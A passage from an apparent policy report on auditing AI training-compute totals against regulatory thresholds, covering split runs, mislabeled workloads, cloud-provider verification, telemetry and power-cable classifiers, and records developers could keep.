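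The method is also untested. Seferis and Fist argue each case but run no experiments or simulations, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't resemble frontier training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of classifying workloads reliably even when they are split across accounts, providers and clusters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider that hosts it. That seems too strong for the first screen, which mostly measures size. Disguise matters more at inspection, when someone has to separate real inference services from the rest.

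This design leaves two gaps. The rules add up each customer's jobs separately, so three subsidiaries with separate accounts count as three customers unless identity checks connect them. A developer that owns its chips, as the example company does, has no cloud provider to report it.

Parallel jobs are the hardest problem, because the method links jobs by the traffic between them. Seferis and Fist think that even cutting this traffic a thousandfold would leave enough to detect. A rough calculation supports them. INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet, synchronised its copies once every 38 minutes. Training a model with 500 billion parameters the same way, with two bytes for each parameter, would require every site to send about a terabyte each time, or 3.8 petabytes over 100 days. This averages only 3.5 gigabits a second, about 1% of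 the 300 gigabits in the Commerce proposal, but it is a lot of data to send regularly to one place.

Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They think developers could probably mask such patterns, and that providers would struggle to detect them without sharing information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs.

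Seferis and Fist concede one failure case, in which the parts of a split job need almost no communication during training. For example, a developer might train the components of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end, though researchers have done this only at small scale. The Commission's rule on merged weights would count all the components, but a provider that looked only at network traffic would see several seemingly unrelated jobs.

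### The running example

Suppose the company divides its 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations of training equally among three subsidiaries, so that each does about 3.5 × 10²⁵. The subsidiaries train in turn, each using its own account at a different site and starting from the parameters the previous one produced.

| What the rule adds up | Largest total | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
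| One cluster | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| One customer account | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| One corporate group | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| One model | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The per-model result assumes that the law treats the subsidiaries' work as the developer's own. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ applies to the run either way, since each part alone exceeds it. Separate owners wouldn't change much in the EU. The second stage uses as much compute as the first, and the third uses half as much as the first two together, so each exceeds one third of the compute used before it and makes its owner a provider.

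Seferis and Fist's screen would also flag every part, because it counts operations at the peak rate. Training takes 72% of the company's accelerator-hours, or 3.08 × 10²⁶ operations at peak, so each subsidiary's third is 1.03 × 10²⁶. An inspector who then measured the operations a subsidiary actually performed would find only 3.5 × 10²⁵ and might close the case, unless the inspection also covered where the starting parameters came from.

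## Checking a declared classification

Each subsidiary in the last example could show an inspector accurate figures and still hide a reportable model. The figures may also be inaccurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the EU, the United States and the UK and concludes that all three have relied on developers' self-reported compute totals, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

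An auditor may be a regulator's inspector, an outside firm or the developer's own compliance staff. For any of them, it makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to collect, because it leaves fewer questions to resolve with evidence that is harder to collect.

| Order | Evidence | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's written method | Which workloads the developer counts, and why | Whether each job has the right label |
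| 2 | Scheduler and billing records | Which chips each job held, and for how long | The purpose of a job, beyond its label |
| 3 | Two estimates of compute | That the total is roughly right | Errors smaller than a factor of two, and wrong labels |
| 4 | The cloud provider's data | Chip hours and network traffic, from a second company | Work on chips the developer owns |
| 5 | Physical measurement | Whether a chip is training a model | Which model, and whether the law counts the work |

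### The written method and the job records

The European Commission has the strongest powers to demand this evidence. It can require information from a provider and test the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that haven't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more requests, because the Commission's AI Office knows less about how they comply.

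These powers don't coincide with the disputes over labels. The example company exceeds the EU's threshold however it labels its rollouts, so the label matters only under the 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Developers don't routinely report their totals in those states, so a check would probably follow an incident or a complaint, perhaps years after the run.

The auditor should read the written method before looking at any numbers. In the example, one sentence in the method about rollouts changes the total by 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The date on the method matters too, because a company that wrote it before the run can't have chosen its interpretation to fit the result.

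The auditor next checks that the scheduler log accounts for all available accelerator-hours, with idle time as its own entry. The example company's 50,000 accelerators were available for 120 million accelerator-hours over the 100 days. The auditor can compare the total with invoices, purchase records and reservations, which other departments or companies produced.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter version for treaties between states. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register by re-running a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that too few unexplained chip hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think the trusted computers would be hard to provide, but a domestic regulator could count the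 unexplained chip hours without them.

On the narrow reading, which counts only pre-training and updates, the example company is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations below the 10²⁶ threshold. Training at 40% of peak would perform that many operations in 6.5% of the cluster's hours. The company's records can therefore rule out a reportable run only if they account for at least 93.5% of those hours.

An auditor can test the labels by checking a random sample of accelerator-hours instead of reading every job. If 6.5% of the hours were training labeled as something else, a random sample of 45 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should sample hours rather than jobs, so that large jobs come up more often, and draw them from the billing records, so that the sample doesn't depend on the developer's own list. For each hour, the job's configuration and output files show whether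 the job saved changed parameters. Sampling works well against false labels, but it can't settle an honest disagreement about whether rollouts are training.

### Agreement between two estimates

The auditor can then compare the estimate based on chip hours with the one based on parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer hasn't complied, and a factor of two as normal. They also describe estimating compute from a model's test scores, because pre-training compute predicts performance fairly well. A regulator could use this estimate to spot-check models whose declared totals are far below the threshold.

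These comparisons catch large errors but help little near the threshold. A developer that declares 9 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.8 × 10²⁶, and the discrepancy would look like ordinary measurement error. Agreement between the two estimates also doesn't show that the compute was classified correctly. If the example company leaves its rollouts out of both calculations, the estimates will still match.

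Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparison can't expose outright fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs. They recommend protecting whistleblowers, and the AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. An employee may be the best source on a false label, because meters don't record why a training job was filed under "experiments", but the engineer who was told to file it there knows.

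### What cloud providers can add

A cloud provider has its own record of what a developer rented. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers take on four roles in AI regulation:

- as securers, they protect models and data from theft;
- as record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute;
- as verifiers, they check customers' identities and what customers declare about their work;
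- as enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

The verifier's role matters most for mixed-use compute. Heim and colleagues suggest that the compute provider take this role. The provider would first list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, then collect labelled examples of work on that hardware and use them to define what each kind of work looks like. When a customer rents such hardware, the provider would confirm the customer's identity, ask what the work is, check the answer automatically and follow up if the check is inconclusive. It would tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

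Providers already hold much of the data needed to check a classification. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and reviewed their privacy policies. All providers bill by hardware and hours, and they monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy. Some also collect readings from individual machines, such as how busy the accelerators are. Providers generally don't look at customers' code or data, so they can't tell which dataset a job used or which model it changed.

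The arrangement is weakest when the provider and the developer have the same interests. Heim and colleagues cite Google, a developer with its own data centres, and the close partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. Both sides gain from fast progress, so they have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

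#### What has come of the proposal

The order behind the reporting duty in the January 2024 cloud proposal is no longer in force, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department again addressed data centres, this time through an interim final rule on export controls. Under the rule, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from China or other restricted countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance", counted across one data centre or several linked ones.

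Total processing performance is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them together reach the limit. Reaching the capacity trigger in the department's 2024 reporting proposal would have taken about 101,000 H100s.

Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that the export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change as an apparent expansion of the department's authority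 and notes that the department had earlier supported a bill to grant that power, so a legal challenge seems possible.

The rule requires data centres to keep records and check identities, as Heim and colleagues wanted, but it focuses mainly on who the customer is. What the chips are doing matters only in some cases. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, provided that companies report using the exemption. The licence requirement also covers access used to train models for restricted companies. A data centre that relies on the exemption, or wants to be sure the requirement doesn't apply, has to know what its customers are running.

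#### The confidentiality objection

Customers choose a cloud provider partly because it promises not to look at their work, and the law also protects their privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, filed comments on the January 2024 proposal. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that the proposal would have forced providers to hand over subscriber details, such as email addresses and payment information, that the Stored Communications Act bars them from disclosing without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT also objected to how much data providers would collect about ordinary customers and how long they would keep it.

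Heim and colleagues partly address concerns about customer confidentiality. Their scheme would cover only the few customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, and it relies on hours, power and traffic, not on code or data. They also describe confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else, though nobody has fully validated it for this purpose. These measures are less reassuring to foreign customers, who may fear that the scheme will let one government see into another country's AI industry.

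Europe faces the same problem in reverse, because about 75% of data centres are outside it, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. This avoids most of the confidentiality objection, since customers choose to disclose their own records. It would suit honest developers near the threshold but would not expose dishonest ones, who would not request the data.

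### Measuring what the chips are doing

Workload classification uses records or physical measurements to identify what kind of work hardware is doing. It can distinguish training from inference because only training includes a backward pass and parameter update, which change how the chip uses power and memory over time.

A single snapshot of a chip's activity isn't enough to tell training from non-training work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt, for example, keeps a chip about as busy as training does. Their classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over several seconds.

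Earlier classifiers for AI jobs had reached about 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted that the figure would hold in a working data centre, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Two experiments later that year provided better evidence.

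#### Readings from inside the chip

In work published in June, Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report without slowing down: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were either other work, such as scientific computing and video processing, or idle chips.

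The researchers then built a classifier to label 30-second stretches of the recordings as training or non-training, and tested it on runs it hadn't learned from. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they held back all the data from one GPU model and tested on that model, which suggests that a regulator wouldn't need to rebuild the classifier for every new Nvidia chip.

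The conditions were much simpler than those on a frontier cluster. All the runs together took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes each, and none used more than eight chips in one machine. The experiment did not include an inference service with many simultaneous users, which is the main workload an auditor of a mixed-use cluster has to distinguish from training. It also covered only Nvidia chips, so it provides little evidence about the Trainium chips at Project Rainier.

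The readings must also be genuine. A cloud provider controls the machines it rents out and can collect the readings itself. A developer that owns its chips could alter the readings before an inspector saw them, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant chips and signed readings. Chips that securely meter their own operations would be better, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

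#### Readings from the power cable

An auditor can avoid relying on the developer's software by measuring from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its output ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 open models, with ten recordings per model for inference and for each of three ways of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip.

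The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the accuracy, so cheaper equipment would probably work. Because the auditor owns the sensor, the developer can't substitute false readings without interfering with it.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. They made every training recording long enough to include at least one full parameter update, so a run with longer steps would need longer recordings. Inspectors would need physical access, probably continuous. A fast sensor also raises a confidentiality problem, because attackers in earlier work cited by the study recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals.

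Both classifiers did worse on training that someone had deliberately disguised, and in the hardest cases they sometimes caught less than half of it.

### What 98% accuracy buys

Suppose an auditor runs the classifier from Rahman and Tajdari's experiment on 10,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are training, and its error rates stay the same. It would flag about 989 of the training jobs and miss 11. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,000, about 275 jobs, so 78% of the 1,264 flagged jobs would be training.

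In the experiment, 97% of what the classifier flagged was training, because training made up most of the data, but that share falls as training becomes rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 jobs were training, the classifier would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 303 others, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

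The classifier gives a probability for each recording, so the auditor can choose how high it must be to flag the recording as training. Flagging at a lower probability catches more training but raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to prefer a lower cutoff and a cloud provider to prefer a higher one.

A size limit helps more than either setting. Only a very large job, or a set of linked jobs, can come near 10²⁶ operations, and these are few enough for a person to review each one. A long job also gives the classifier thousands of recordings. Random mistakes would cancel out across them, but systematic ones wouldn't, such as always mistaking one type of customer service for training.

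The classifier is most useful to an auditor for choosing which jobs to examine. The auditor could have used it to decide which of the 45 sampled hours to look at first.

### The running example

Even a perfect classifier would identify only what the chips did, and the law may classify the same work differently. For the example company, the two classifications differ on 28% of the accelerator-hours.

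| Workload | Share of hours | What the chips appear to be doing | European Commission's reading | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48% | Training | Counts | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 4% | Training | Counts | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 14% | Inference | Counts | No |
| Private synthetic data | 6% | Inference | Counts | No |
| Experiments | 8% | Training | Doesn't count | No |
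| Evaluations | 2% | Inference | Doesn't count | Yes |
| Customer inference | 18% | Inference | Doesn't count | Yes |

The classifier would miss the 20% of hours that went to rollouts and synthetic data, and would wrongly include the 8% that went to experiments.

If the auditor added up everything that looked like training, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, compared with 1.06 × 10²⁶ under the Commission's reading. The totals are close only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The auditor's total leaves out 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations that count and includes 1.4 × 10²⁵ that don't. Had the company run half as many experiments, the auditor's total would have dropped to 9.6 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, while the Commission's would have stayed the same.

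The classifier also can't tell which model a job trained. It would give the same label to the company's pre-training run and an unrelated experiment, but a run trigger adds up compute for each model separately. An auditor can identify the model from the job's files. Each training job starts from one set of saved parameters and writes another, so the auditor can trace the released model back to its first run. The training job's log also lists the data it read, so the auditor can trace rollouts and synthetic data in a similar way.

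### Records worth keeping

Erben and colleagues would have providers keep cluster specifications, utilisation figures, the method and its assumptions, the training time and the model's design. These support the size of the total. A developer with mixed-use compute also needs evidence for its labels, which is much easier to collect during the work than afterwards. The following records would cover both:

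- the written method, with its date, the legal reading it adopts for each kind of workload, and every later change;
- the scheduler log, showing each job's chips, start and end times, and the purpose its owner gave when submitting it;
- invoices, reservations and purchase records that cover the same hours, including idle time and rented chips;
- measured utilisation for each kind of workload, with the number format and an explanation of how the developer measured it;
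- for every training job, the saved parameters it started from and the ones it produced;
- token counts for training, rollouts and synthetic data, including the outputs the developer discarded;
- for each generated dataset, the model that wrote it, the models that later trained on it, and the date of any publication;
- both compute estimates, with an explanation of any gap between them;
- forecasts made before the run, with the assumptions about customer demand behind them;
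- for abandoned runs and experiments, a note of whether any parameters or data went into a later model.
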